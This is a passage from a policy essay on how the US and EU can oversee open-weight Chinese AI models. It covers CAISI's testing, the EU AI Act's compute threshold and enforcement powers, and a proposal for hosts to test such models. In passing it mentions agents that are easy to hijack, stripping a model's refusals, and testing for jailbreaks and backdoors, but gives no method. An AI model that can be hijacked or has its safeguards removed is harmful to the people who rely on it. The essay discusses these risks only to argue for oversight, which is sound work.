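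The harder objection is that a state tester can't repair the model. When CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, it could only advise users to add protection, whereas DeepSeek could have retrained the model before release. Even a report on day three leaves the faulty weights in circulation, unless the developer has held them back and is willing to act on the findings.

Governments that accept China's position on AI may dismiss a CAISI warning as part of the trade war, even when the measurement is sound. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Chinese state media call American technology controls an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain". In July, President Xi Jinping presented AI as an "international public good" and launched a new organisation in Shanghai to promote cooperation on it, with a particular appeal to developing countries.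 Governments that accept this view are also among the most likely to build public services on Chinese weights, because the models are cheap and they can run them domestically.

### Europe puts the duty on the developer

The European Union's AI Act instead makes the company test its own model. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Companies that release weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

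Makers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. They must also evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, including attacks on the safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks to examine: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, CAISI has tested Chinese models thoroughly only for hacking. No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories, though a company can meet the legal duties without signing.

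The threshold doesn't catch every model that has worried Washington. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is

6 × parameters active per token × tokens of training text.

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the base of R1, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the threshold. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as V3. If the same share of them is active and Moonshot trained on as much text, K3 needed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations and would be covered. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's law on frontier developers has a threshold of 10²⁶, so it would cover neither model.

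The Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's documents. If they are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or hire experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On paper, the Commission can therefore test models, as CAISI can, and also make developers act.

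The Commission does not appear to have used these powers on a Chinese model by early December 2026. European action against DeepSeek has come mainly from privacy regulators. The Act also gives models that were on the market before August 2025, such as the original R1, until August 2027 to comply. Twelve days after the power to fine took effect, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to do safety work, but it cited the model's hacking skill as the reason.

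Even if the Commission acts, it will face the same limits as any regulator of open-weight models. A recall can't reach copies already downloaded, and a company with no office or customers in Europe could ignore a fine. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, so a person who spends an afternoon removing a model's refusals does not take them on. The duty to test before release is still worth having because it falls on the developer, the only party that can change the model for every user.

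As a middle way, Remler also suggests that NIST write testing guidelines for American companies that host models from adversary countries. Before offering a model to customers, a host would test it for hijacking, jailbreaks, bias, backdoors and weak safeguards, and publish the results. The guidelines would be best practice rather than law, but American regulators and customers can influence the host, which has the weights and can add the filter that the Chinese developer left out. These measures would not protect people who run the weights on their own computers.
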